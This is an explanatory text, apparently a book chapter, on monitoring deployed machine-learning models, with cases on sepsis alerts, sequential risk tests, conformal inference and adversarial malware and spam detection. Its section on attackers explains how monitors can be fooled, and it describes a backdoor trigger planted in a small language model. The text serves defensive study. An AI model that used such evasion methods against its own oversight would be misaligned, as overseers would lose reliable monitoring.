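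The model may have ranked patients by sepsis risk as well as before, even though it issued more alerts. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were probably sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which the model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts.

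Suppose a septic patient scores 9 and a patient without sepsis scores 4. If a viral fever adds three points to both scores, they become 12 and 7. The septic patient still ranks higher, so the AUC stays the same, but the other patient now crosses the alert threshold of 6. If this happens across a whole ward, nurses receive far more false alarms.

Nurses noticed the extra alerts at once, but the hospital would have needed to wait for diagnoses to recalculate the AUC. A sequential test like those described in the next section, run on the daily number of alerts, could also have raised an alarm. The pandemic does not explain the earlier AUC of 0.63, because those data end in October 2019. Michigan Medicine later returned to the original model and used it for alerts until it installed the revised version in 2024.

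Finlayson and colleagues list less dramatic changes that can have similar effects. An update to the health record software may redefine a variable the model uses. A hospital may take over rural clinics with different patients. Higher payments for sepsis have led hospitals to record the diagnosis more often. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that each hospital set up a committee to watch for such changes, give staff an easy way to report odd predictions, and run a model silently in a new setting before anyone acts on its scores.

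### Predictions made before clinicians act

Kamran and colleagues tested whether the original model's scores added to what clinicians already knew. They took 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine from October 2018 to December 2020 and calculated the results three times, each time discarding more of the later scores. The strictest version kept only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, since these orders suggest that a clinician already suspects sepsis.

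| Scores included | AUC | Share of alerts that were correct | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. The original model uses antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's prescription can raise the score. Researchers call this label leakage, because the input already reflects the doctor's judgement about whether the patient has sepsis. Since 4.9% of hospitalisations involved sepsis, alerts that are right 5% of the time are about as informative as picking patients at random.

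Part of the drop has other causes. Less information is available early in a hospital stay, and the AUC of a simpler model that ignored clinicians' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Using each patient's highest score may also have lowered the AUC, because patients without sepsis often had several days to reach a high score, while septic patients had only the hours before treatment. A lactate order is also an imperfect sign that doctors suspect sepsis, because they request the test for other reasons too. Even so, the original model's AUC fell further than the simpler model's, as one would expect if the original model relied on clinicians' decisions.

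Evidence from other hospitals was mixed. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied two county emergency departments, where the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, which found that the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The study that used diagnosis codes reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced the alert. But it compared patients before and after the change, and Dutta and colleagues warn that greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if the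 alert saved no one.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using one set of fixed weights, and each hospital can train it on its own patients. It also uses a different definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, which requires signs of both infection and organ failure. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

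Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. To compare the sites fairly, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Threshold score | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
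| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new model beat the original at every site. Before clinicians acted, its AUC was between 0.80 and 0.90, and its median warning was 1.4 to 7.1 hours. Dutta and colleagues, who ran the model silently at Mass General Brigham in Boston, found little or no drop in performance when they excluded scores from after clinicians ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. When they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, still far above the original's 0.47. The revision seems to have fixed much of the leakage.

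The figures in the table leave out some difficult cases. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the model caught about 42% of sepsis cases there instead of 60%.

False alarms also remain common, partly because sepsis is rare. The share of alerts that are correct, known as the positive predictive value (PPV), depends on the sensitivity $s$, the share $c$ of patients without sepsis who set off no alert, and the share $\pi$ of patients who have sepsis:

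$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

With $s$ at 60% and $c$ at 95%, the PPV is 43% if 6% of patients have sepsis but only 20% if 2% do. The model ranks patients equally well in both cases. This is why MetroHealth has the highest AUC in the table but a lower PPV than Oregon, where sepsis is more than three times as common.

Dutta and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied three definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 encounters. The last column uses thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms.

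| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The model's AUC was highest under the SEP-1 definition of sepsis, although about 93% of its alerts would be false. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the model flagged 21% of encounters at the balanced threshold, and no more than half of its alerts were correct at any threshold.

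The results look even worse if each score has to predict sepsis within hours. In their analysis of whole hospital stays, Wong and colleagues counted an alert as correct if the patient developed sepsis at any later point. When they counted only sepsis within four hours, they found that staff would have had to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts to find one case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint on the same version, reports an AUC of 0.86 per patient but only 0.62 per prediction. Silencing repeated alerts for eight hours reduces interruptions but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. A hospital could instead use the score to put patients on a watchlist, where the exact timing matters less.

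Neither evaluation measured whether the new alerts led to fewer deaths. A model could meet minimum values for AUC, sensitivity and PPV and still not help patients if staff ignore its alerts or would have acted just as early without them.

### How alerts contaminate the labels

To measure an alert's accuracy after deployment, a hospital needs to know which patients had sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, researchers identify a suspected infection from orders for a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders.

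Suppose the model flags 100 patients, of whom 12 have sepsis. Ten others have failing kidneys for a reason unrelated to infection. Because of the alert, their doctors order cultures and several doses of antibiotics. All ten may now meet the definition of sepsis, which would raise the measured PPV from 12% to 22% even though the model has identified no additional cases of sepsis.

Alerts can also make the model look worse than it is. If an alert leads to early treatment and the patient's organs never fail, the records show no sepsis, and the helpful alert counts as a false alarm. If the model and staff both miss a patient's sepsis, and the patient never receives cultures and antibiotics, the records also show no sepsis, so the missing alert doesn't count as an error.

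Wong and colleagues acknowledge that such effects may have inflated their accuracy figures. They offer as reassurance that the rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the new version arrived and that the old version had already been sending alerts. But the rate could have stayed stable because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, and the old alerts may have affected the earlier rate. The Boston test is less prone to this problem because clinicians never saw the scores. A hospital that already depends on alerts cannot easily repeat that test because it would have to withhold warnings that might help patients.

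The problem can persist after retraining. If doctors often test feverish patients because the old model flagged them, more of those patients will have a sepsis label in the records, and a new model trained on those records will give fever more weight.

### Change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before it makes a significant change to an authorised device, which is a burden if the software needs frequent retraining. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

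The FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI, first issued in December 2024, asks for:

- a description of each planned change, which must keep the device within its intended use
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it against criteria set in advance, and releasing the update to users
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination, and of how the protocol controls those risks

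For a hypothetical sepsis device, the plan might allow retraining once a year on recent patients. The manufacturer could release the new model only if, at every hospital in the test, it caught at least 60% of sepsis cases before clinicians acted and at least 20% of its alerts were correct. Otherwise, the old model would stay in use.

Such a plan mainly controls changes that the manufacturer makes. In April 2020 the patients changed while the model stayed the same, so a plan for yearly retraining would not by itself have stopped the false alarms. On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments, due by 1 December, on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. It asked which measures and data sources work, what should trigger a response when performance falls, and how users' behaviour affects the results. The request created no duties, unlike the monitoring article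 in the European AI Act.

These rules also apply only to software that legally counts as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some programs that support clinicians' decisions if they meet certain conditions, including letting the clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA's 2022 guidance listed software that alerts staff to sepsis as an example of a device. In January 2026, the FDA revised this guidance and relaxed its approach to some programs that offer a single recommendation. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, which has FDA authorisation, reached an AUC of 0.81 in outside testing, according to *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction*. The original Epic model spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA authorisation, so its users had no approved change control plan.

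Local training makes approval harder because each hospital gets a different model. A change control plan can cover local versions if the manufacturer specifies how it will test each one. For Epic's revised model, those tests would have to account for thresholds that ranged from 14 to 37 across four health systems.

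## Statistical alarms for a deployed model

A system that met its objective at launch has to keep meeting it, so testing has to continue for as long as people use the system. Each test uses routine statistics to compare recent performance with a limit, allowing for chance. Repeating the test every day for years is harder than running it once, because each repetition is another opportunity for a false alarm.

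### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Suppose a model always makes mistakes on 8% of cases. Every evening, an engineer tests whether that day's error rate is significantly above 8%, using the common 5% significance level. On any one day she has a 5% chance of a false alarm. After $n$ days, the chance that she has had at least one is:

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

This is 40% after 10 days, 79% after 30 and 99% after 90, although nothing about the model has changed.

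Pooling all the data since launch slows the buildup of false alarms but doesn't stop it. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated data streams with a fixed average and computed an ordinary lower confidence bound on that average, designed to be wrong 10% of the time. When they computed the bound once per stream, it kept to that rate. When they recomputed it as data arrived, it was soon wrong at least once in more than 10% of streams.

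The engineer could divide her 5% among the tests and give later ones smaller shares. Under one scheme that Podkopaev and Ramdas examine, the first test would get about 3%, the tenth 0.03% and the hundredth 0.0003%. The total never exceeds 5%, but the later tests need very strong evidence, so she may miss a real failure for a long time.

Sequential tests waste less of the evidence. Many of them work like a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who bets each day that the model has got worse, at odds that would be fair if it hadn't. Her wealth at time $t$ is $M_t$. If the model is unchanged, no strategy makes her wealth grow on average, and a result called Ville's inequality limits how often she can get lucky:

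$$P(M_t \ge c\,M_0 \text{ for some } t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{c}$$

If an engineer raises the alarm only when the gambler's wealth reaches 100 times its starting value, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long she monitors the model. If the model has got worse, sensible bets increase the gambler's wealth.

### From a tolerance to an alarm

Podkopaev and Ramdas use tests of this kind to monitor a model's risk, which is its average loss, such as its error rate. Their null hypothesis is that the risk in use, $R_T$, exceeds the risk on the source data, $R_S$, by no more than a tolerance:

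$$H_0: \; R_T \le R_S + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

The procedure has four steps:

1. The engineer chooses a loss, a tolerance $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ and the largest acceptable probability $\delta$ of ever raising a false alarm.
2. She measures the model on labelled source data and computes an upper bound $U_S$ on the source risk. This bound is wrong with probability at most $\delta/2$.
3. After launch, she updates a lower bound $L_t$ on the risk in use whenever true labels arrive. The probability that this bound is ever wrong, at any time, is also at most $\delta/2$.
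4. She raises the alarm when $L_t > U_S + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$.

If the null hypothesis is true, an alarm can happen only when at least one of the bounds is wrong, so the probability of an alarm is at most $\delta$. The proof requires independent cases and a loss with a fixed maximum, but it doesn't restrict the kind of shift.

Suppose a model errs on 8% of 1,000 source examples and the tolerance is 5 points. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, a source sample of that size put the upper bound on the source risk about 2.5 points above the measured risk. With the same margin here, the alarm sounds when the lower bound on the error rate in use passes 15.5%. If the true error rates are 8% on the source and 14% in use, the model has exceeded its limit of 13%, but the lower bound will probably settle just below 14% and never set off the alarm. A larger source sample would bring the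 alarm threshold closer to the limit. The engineer could also replace the relative limit with a performance floor, such as 80% accuracy, which requires no estimate of the source risk.

A monitor that has raised no alarm is only weak evidence that a model is still good enough. The guarantee covers only false alarms, and in the first days after launch the lower bound is low because there is little data.

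### Harmless shifts and slow averages

Many older methods raise an alarm at any change in the data. Podkopaev and Ramdas object that retraining a model or calling in an expert is expensive, and that some changes are harmless. For example, if two classes of input lie far apart, the inputs can shift a long way without crossing the boundary between the classes.

They trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits, set the alarm's tolerance at 10 points, and then fed the network distorted images. Only shifting the digit horizontally or vertically consistently set off the alarm, although this is arguably the mildest distortion to the human eye. In a second experiment they added fog to photographs, and only the thickest of three levels consistently did harm. An engineer who judged the images by eye might have intervened in the wrong cases. Both experiments used artificial distortions,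 and both supplied the true labels immediately, which few real systems can do.

When the data keep drifting, there is no single risk in use. Podkopaev and Ramdas then monitor the running risk, the average since launch:

$$\bar{R}_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} R_i$$

This average responds slowly after a long good period. Suppose a model handles the same number of cases each day, and its error rate is 8% for 1,000 days and then jumps to 30%. The running risk does not pass 13% until 295 days after the jump, and the alarm comes later still. If a contract set a floor for every day, the model would break it on the first bad day.

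Starting a new test at every time step solves much of this problem, because the newest tests use only recent data. The engineer responds to the first alarm from any test. False alarms then become unavoidable in the long run, but the average wait for one is at least $1/\delta$ steps, or 1,000 days for daily tests with $\delta = 0.001$. For a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected detection delay shrinks as the harm grows.

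### Adaptive conformal inference

When conditions change, engineers can let a model give vaguer answers instead of stopping it. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) applies this idea to prediction sets, which are ranges or lists of answers that should contain the correct one with a stated frequency, such as 90%.

The basic method, conformal inference, uses a model's past errors to set a range around its next prediction. If 90% of a shop's earlier sales forecasts were within 40 units of the truth, the next forecast becomes a range of 40 units either side of the model's estimate. This works, with a small correction for sample size, if the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. When customers' habits drift, a range based on last year's errors may be too narrow.

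Gibbs and Candès adjust the range after each outcome. Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate and $\alpha_t$ the working error level at time $t$. A lower level produces a larger set. After each prediction, $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 if it contained it:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

The step size $\gamma$ determines how fast the level moves. With a target of 0.10, a step size of 0.05 and a current level of 0.10, the two possible updates are:

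- after a miss, $0.10 + 0.05(0.10 - 1) = 0.055$, so the next set is larger
- after a hit, $0.10 + 0.05(0.10 - 0) = 0.105$, so the next set is slightly smaller

A miss lowers the level by nine times as much as a hit raises it, so the two balance when one set in ten misses. The level also cannot run away. Below zero, the set contains every possible answer and cannot miss, which pushes the level back up. From these facts Gibbs and Candès derive a bound on the miss rate over $T$ predictions:

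$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \;\le\; \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}$$

With the numbers above and a starting level of 0.10, the right-hand side is $19/T$. After 1,000 predictions, the overall miss rate must lie between 8.1% and 11.9% for any sequence of data. In their experiments, Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005, which makes the level steadier but loosens the bound to about $181/T$.

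In tests on forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate, a fixed level failed badly for Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive level kept coverage near 90%. Another test simulated the county results of the 2020 US presidential election arriving from east to west. Coverage with a fixed level dropped each time the count reached a new time zone, while the adaptive level kept it near the target.

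*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker than the usual one because it concerns an average over time. Suppose the first 90 sets, on easy cases, all contain the right answer. The level climbs from 0.10 to 0.55, and the sets become small. If hard cases then arrive, 13 sets in a row can miss the right answer before the level falls below zero. The long-run average will recover, but that does not help the people whose cases were missed. Gibbs and Candès show that coverage at a single moment stays close to the target on average if the shift is small, but only under assumptions about how the data change.

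The guarantee also doesn't limit the size of the sets. After those 13 misses the level is $-0.035$, so the next seven sets contain every possible answer, which for a sales forecast means every number. A system could reach exactly 90% coverage by giving every possible answer nine times out of ten and no answer the tenth time. A useful contract would therefore limit the size of the sets as well as the miss rate. The update also requires the correct answer after every prediction, and Gibbs and Candès leave the case where correct answers arrive late as an open problem.

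### Why a monitor needs labels

Suppose a lender uses a model to predict which applicants will repay. Interest rates rise, and people who would have repaid last year now default. The applicants have the same incomes, jobs and debts as before, so this is a concept shift with no change in the inputs.

A monitor that uses only the applications would receive the same data in a year when rates stayed low, so it has the same chance of raising an alarm in both years. If its false alarm rate is 5%, it detects the real failure 5% of the time. Adding the model's predictions and confidence scores doesn't help, because the model computes them from the same applications. Only repayment records can reveal the difference, and they may take a year to arrive.

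A few true labels can go a long way if a second model fills in the rest. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let an automatic labeller guess the missing answers and then correct for its mistakes. With full reliance on those guesses, the estimate of the risk is:

$$\hat{R} = \hat{R}_{\text{guessed, unlabelled cases}} + \left(\hat{R}_{\text{true, labelled cases}} - \hat{R}_{\text{guessed, labelled cases}}\right)$$

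For example, suppose the estimated error rate on 10,000 unlabelled cases is 6% using the labeller's guessed answers. On 200 labelled cases, the estimate is 5% using guessed answers and 9% using true labels. Adding this four-point difference to the 6% gives a corrected estimate of 10%. A poor labeller makes the estimate noisier and delays the alarm, but on average the correction removes the labeller's bias.

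The limit on false alarms therefore holds however good or bad the labeller is. Zhang and colleagues report that their method monitors faster and more accurately than existing methods on images, a language model and a telecommunications task. The method needs some true labels at every step, taken from a random sample of current cases. A lender has no such sample, because it has no repayment records for the applicants it refused.

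### Telling concept shift from a change in inputs

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the betting idea to identify what kind of shift has happened. Its main monitor measures how unusual each new case is, for example by the size of the model's prediction error, and ranks it among earlier cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The monitor bets against this and accumulates wealth when the ranks are uneven.

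A second monitor does the same with the inputs alone. When it detects a change, the main monitor starts to give more weight to those earlier cases that resemble the new ones. This adjustment can absorb a mild covariate shift. The two monitors together suggest a diagnosis:

| Inputs-only monitor | Main monitor | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alarm | A mild covariate shift that the reweighting has absorbed |
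| Detects a change | Alarm | A covariate shift too large to absorb |
| No change | Alarm | A concept shift |

The last row is the lender's case, and the main monitor can detect it only because it uses true labels. Prinster and colleagues measured how many cases passed between a concept shift and the alarm, with the chance of ever raising a false alarm set to 1%:

| Dataset | Prinster and colleagues | Method from Podkopaev and Ramdas |
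|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

The new method was more than three times as fast on all three datasets. Most of this advantage disappeared when both methods were allowed occasional false alarms in the long run, and on bicycle rentals the delays were almost equal, at 156 and 154 cases. The methods also test different things. A concept shift that made the model more accurate could set off the main monitor in *WATCH*, but not a test of risk.

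Early versions of the paper claimed that the ranks are independent under broad conditions, but a counterexample with three observations disproved this. The theorem, corrected after publication, now assumes that each new case may depend on which earlier cases occurred, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues say that the correction does not affect the experiments, because the covariate-shift setting they used meets this condition.

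### Monitoring without labels

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for users who have no labels. Its null hypothesis is that the model's accuracy has dropped by more than a set margin. The filter returns "suitable" if the data are strong evidence against this, and "inconclusive" otherwise. A small sample therefore tends to produce an "inconclusive" result, whereas in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test it tends to produce no alarm.

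The filter estimates accuracy from signs of confidence, such as the probability the classifier gives its top answer and the gap between its top two. A simple statistical model learns from labelled source data how these signs relate to correct answers, then estimates how many of the user's cases the classifier gets right. In nearly 29,000 experiments on classifying land use from satellite images, the filter never approved a classifier whose accuracy had dropped by more than 3 points, though it occasionally approved ones with smaller drops.

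These results depend on a given confidence score corresponding to the same accuracy on new data as on old data. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on test data, the margin is 5 points, and the filter estimates 92% accuracy on a user's data. The estimated drop of 3 points is within the margin, so the filter approves the classifier. But if true accuracy there is 88%, the real drop is 7 points and the approval is wrong. Pouget and colleagues state that the filter has no guarantee on wrong approvals unless this estimation error is limited. They suggest collecting a small labelled sample from the user and adjusting the margin. In this example, the 4-point overestimate would shrink the margin from 5 points to 1, and the filter would withhold approval. The experiments didn't include this correction.

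Another approach, described by Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, looks for disagreement between models. They train a network whose last layer can take many slightly different forms, all plausible given the training data. On familiar data, they record the largest disagreement between any of these versions and the main model. After launch, they repeat the measurement on new inputs and raise an alarm if disagreement is unusually high. They reason that the training data settle the answer for familiar cases, so plausible models should differ mainly where the data leave room for error.

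Nguyen and colleagues tested this on images, heart disease records and predictions of whether hospital patients would die within 14 days. They report few false alarms under harmless shifts and competitive detection of harmful ones. An earlier test in the same family, Detectron, trains a critic to disagree with the deployed model as much as possible on new data. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) gives the critic a better training objective, which significantly improved detection on heart disease data.

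Disagreement tests work only if models disagree where they are wrong. After the rise in interest rates, every plausible version of the lender's model would make the same outdated predictions. The suitability filter has the same weakness, and Pouget and colleagues limit their claims to covariate shift. Both methods are also designed as single tests, so a team that ran a disagreement test on fresh data every week at a 5% false alarm rate should expect two or three false alarms a year unless it corrected for repeated testing.

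### The competence envelope

Engineers use alarms to detect that a model has got worse. It would also help them to know in advance under which conditions people may rely on it. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, call these conditions the competence envelope. The envelope resembles the operating conditions that EASA wants developers to declare, but its boundary comes from measurements.

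They describe operating conditions by four kinds of stress: drift, scarce training data, contaminated data and limited computing resources. A condition $\omega$ lies inside the envelope if the model passes two checks there:

$$K = \{\omega : C(\omega) \ge 1-\alpha \;\text{ and }\; F(\omega) \ge 1-\beta\}$$

Here $C$ is the coverage of the model's prediction sets, and $F$ is the faithfulness of its explanations, meaning how well they reflect which features drive its decisions. In most of the experiments, Shakhovska and colleagues assess the explanations by how far each feature's importance drifts from a reference.

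One study trained models on 30,066 Telegram messages from war-reporting channels to predict which ones users would forward widely. Coverage fell from 93% in January 2026 to 82% in May as the news changed, but it hardly depended on the amount of training data. The models' explanations hardly changed over time, but they shifted more than twice as far from the reference with 300 training messages as with 4,000. A team that checked only coverage would have approved the model trained on 300 messages, which still had 91% coverage.

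Whether that approval would be a mistake depends on the contract. A bank that must give applicants reasons for a refusal needs stable explanations, but someone who only wants to know which messages will spread may not care about them.

Shakhovska and colleagues prove a theorem that gives a stronger reason to look inside the model. Two models can be identical except that one also responds strongly to a feature that is always zero in the test data. Both then have exactly the same accuracy, calibration and coverage on those data, but the altered model fails when the feature becomes active in use. In their demonstration, its accuracy fell from 82% to 41%. A hidden backdoor works this way, and inspecting the model's weights could reveal it.

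The theorem concerns checks before launch, so monitoring with true labels can still detect the failure after the feature becomes active. The explanation check also compares the model with a clean reference, which a buyer who has only the altered model may lack.

The envelope also comes with a monitor that uses unlabelled inputs to decide when the model should withhold its answer, as some malware detectors do with unfamiliar programs. Shakhovska and colleagues report that the monitor cut errors by 28%. On Reddit posts about climate, its signal had a rank correlation of 0.90 with errors up to six years later. If errors rise steadily, that correlation is less impressive, because anything else that rises with time, including the date, would also correlate with them.

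### Monitoring in practice

The methods above assume that a team has chosen a loss, a tolerance and a source of labels. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 publications, including 36 blogs, white papers and other material from outside academic journals. Because true labels are often unavailable after deployment, teams commonly watch for drift in the inputs or predictions as a substitute for measuring performance. They may retrain after a harmless shift and miss a harmful concept shift.

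Watching inputs is still worthwhile. The causes of failure that Naveed and colleagues list include missing values, wrong formats and faults in the software that supplies the data. A simple check can find a column of blank values within minutes, long before anyone could measure accuracy. Unlike a rising error rate alone, it can also show engineers what to repair.

The review found much more work on performance and drift than on fairness and other aspects of responsible use. It also found that researchers often overlook practitioners' difficulties, and that teams have few automated tools they can adapt to their own needs. An earlier review it cites found little evidence or practical guidance on monitoring AI in healthcare, though hospitals that use tools such as sepsis alerts need such guidance.

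An alarm is useful only if somebody can act on it. *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production* (Bayram and Ahmed, 2024) describes monitoring as one stage in a cycle that continues with retraining, testing and release. It distinguishes robustness, the ability to maintain performance on difficult data, from resilience, the ability of the whole system to recover after a failure. Even with a slower alarm, a team that has a tested backup may do less harm than a team with no plan.

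### Attackers who know the monitor

An attacker who knows the tolerance can stay within it. If a system handles 100,000 cases a month and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, an attacker can cause almost 5,000 extra errors a month with little risk of detection, because the guarantee against false alarms limits the chance of an alarm whenever the average is within tolerance. To cause more errors than that, the attacker can also send thousands of easy inputs to bring the average down.

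The long-run guarantee of Gibbs and Candès holds for every possible sequence of cases, including one chosen by an attacker with full knowledge of the method, as long as the correct answers that come back are genuine. But the attacker can choose when the misses happen, and could send easy cases first so that a run of misses falls on the cases that matter most. The attacker can also make the system useless by causing misses until the sets contain every possible answer.

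Monitors without labels are easier to fool. Pouget and colleagues assume that users supply honest, representative data and acknowledge that someone could manipulate the filter. An attacker could look for inputs that the model gets wrong with high confidence, since the filter would count them as probably correct. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, the versions of the model differ only in their last layer, so an input that misleads the earlier layers can mislead every version in the same way without causing any disagreement.

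Shakhovska and colleagues also tested a backdoor by planting a trigger phrase in a small language model's training data. Coverage on clean data stayed between 88% and 90%, while the share of successful attacks rose from 39% without poisoning to 99%. Labelling a random sample of live cases is a sensible defence because the attacker cannot predict which cases the team will check, but it works poorly against rare attacks. If one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none.

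## Malware detectors tested over time

Malware is software meant to do harm, such as stealing passwords or locking files for ransom. Many malware detectors use machine learning, and they face drift and attack together because malware authors rewrite their programs in response to whatever catches them. *Trident* (2026) cites research that found that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner flags them. A detector that never changes will therefore get worse, partly because malware authors respond to its successes.

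*Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) explains that malware data can undergo all the standard types of shift. For example, concept shift occurs when a new family of malware has the same measured features as harmless apps. In practice it is hard to tell how much each type contributes to a detector's errors, so security researchers usually call all of them "concept drift".

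### A game between a filter and a spammer

Researchers worked out the basic model of this contest for spam. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, argue that methods for ordinary drift are not enough, because they let the data change over time but not in response to the classifier. They describe classification as a game. The filter gains from correct decisions and loses from mistakes, and blocking a legitimate email costs it most. The spammer gains when a spam email gets through and pays for each change to it. For a blocked email $x$, the spammer finds the cheapest altered version $x'$ that would get through, and sends it only if

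$$W(x, x') < \Delta U_A$$

Here $W$ is the cost of the changes and $\Delta U_A$ is the gain from getting past the detector. The attacker's interests limit the attack, since a spammer will not change an email so much that it no longer sells the product.

The filter in the study, a naive Bayes classifier, adds up the evidence from each word. Suppose an email is 6 points over the spam threshold, and each innocent word the spammer adds lowers its score by 0.5. Twelve words are enough to get it past the filter. If each added word reduces the spammer's utility by 1 and getting past the filter raises it by 20, the spammer will add them. If each word lowered the score by only 0.2, the spammer would need 30 words and wouldn't add them.

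The filter can use the same reasoning. For each email that arrives, it estimates how likely it is that the spammer started with a more obvious spam email and disguised it in this way. Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,893 emails to a linguistics mailing list, of which 481 were spam:

| What the spammer does | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the filter that expects an adversary |
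|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not reported |
| Adds up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Replaces up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

These results assume that each side knows the other's costs, that the spammer knows the ordinary filter completely, and that the spammer doesn't expect the filter to adapt. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and study how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to evade it.

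Dalvi and colleagues also let the game continue for many rounds. When the spammer could only add words, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Words the spammer added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and the filter then treated them as innocent again. A test in a single round could measure the filter at its better level, so a performance floor would have to hold at both levels.

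### How earlier tests inflated the scores

By 2018, researchers had published detectors for Android malware with $F_1$ scores of up to 0.99. This score combines precision $P$, the share of flagged apps that are malware, with recall $R$, the share of malware that the detector flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argue that such scores were too high because the tests did not resemble real use. They set three rules for a realistic test:

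- Every app in the training data must be older than every app in the test data.
- Within each test period, malware and harmless apps must come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by the Android functions they use.
- The share of malware in the test must match the share that users meet. For Android they chose 10%, from estimates between 6% and 19%.

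The usual method, ten-fold cross-validation, ignores the order in which apps appeared. Researchers shuffle all the apps, split them into ten parts, and test on each part after training on the other nine. The detector therefore learns from malware that was still unknown when the test apps appeared. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so training on one member can be enough for the detector to recognise the others.

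As with the sepsis alerts, precision rises when positive cases are more common. Suppose a detector flags 80% of malware and 2% of harmless apps. Among 10,000 apps with 10% malware, it correctly flags 800 apps and raises 180 false alarms, for an $F_1$ of 0.81. With 90% malware, the same detector correctly flags 7,200 apps and raises 20 false alarms, for an $F_1$ of 0.89.

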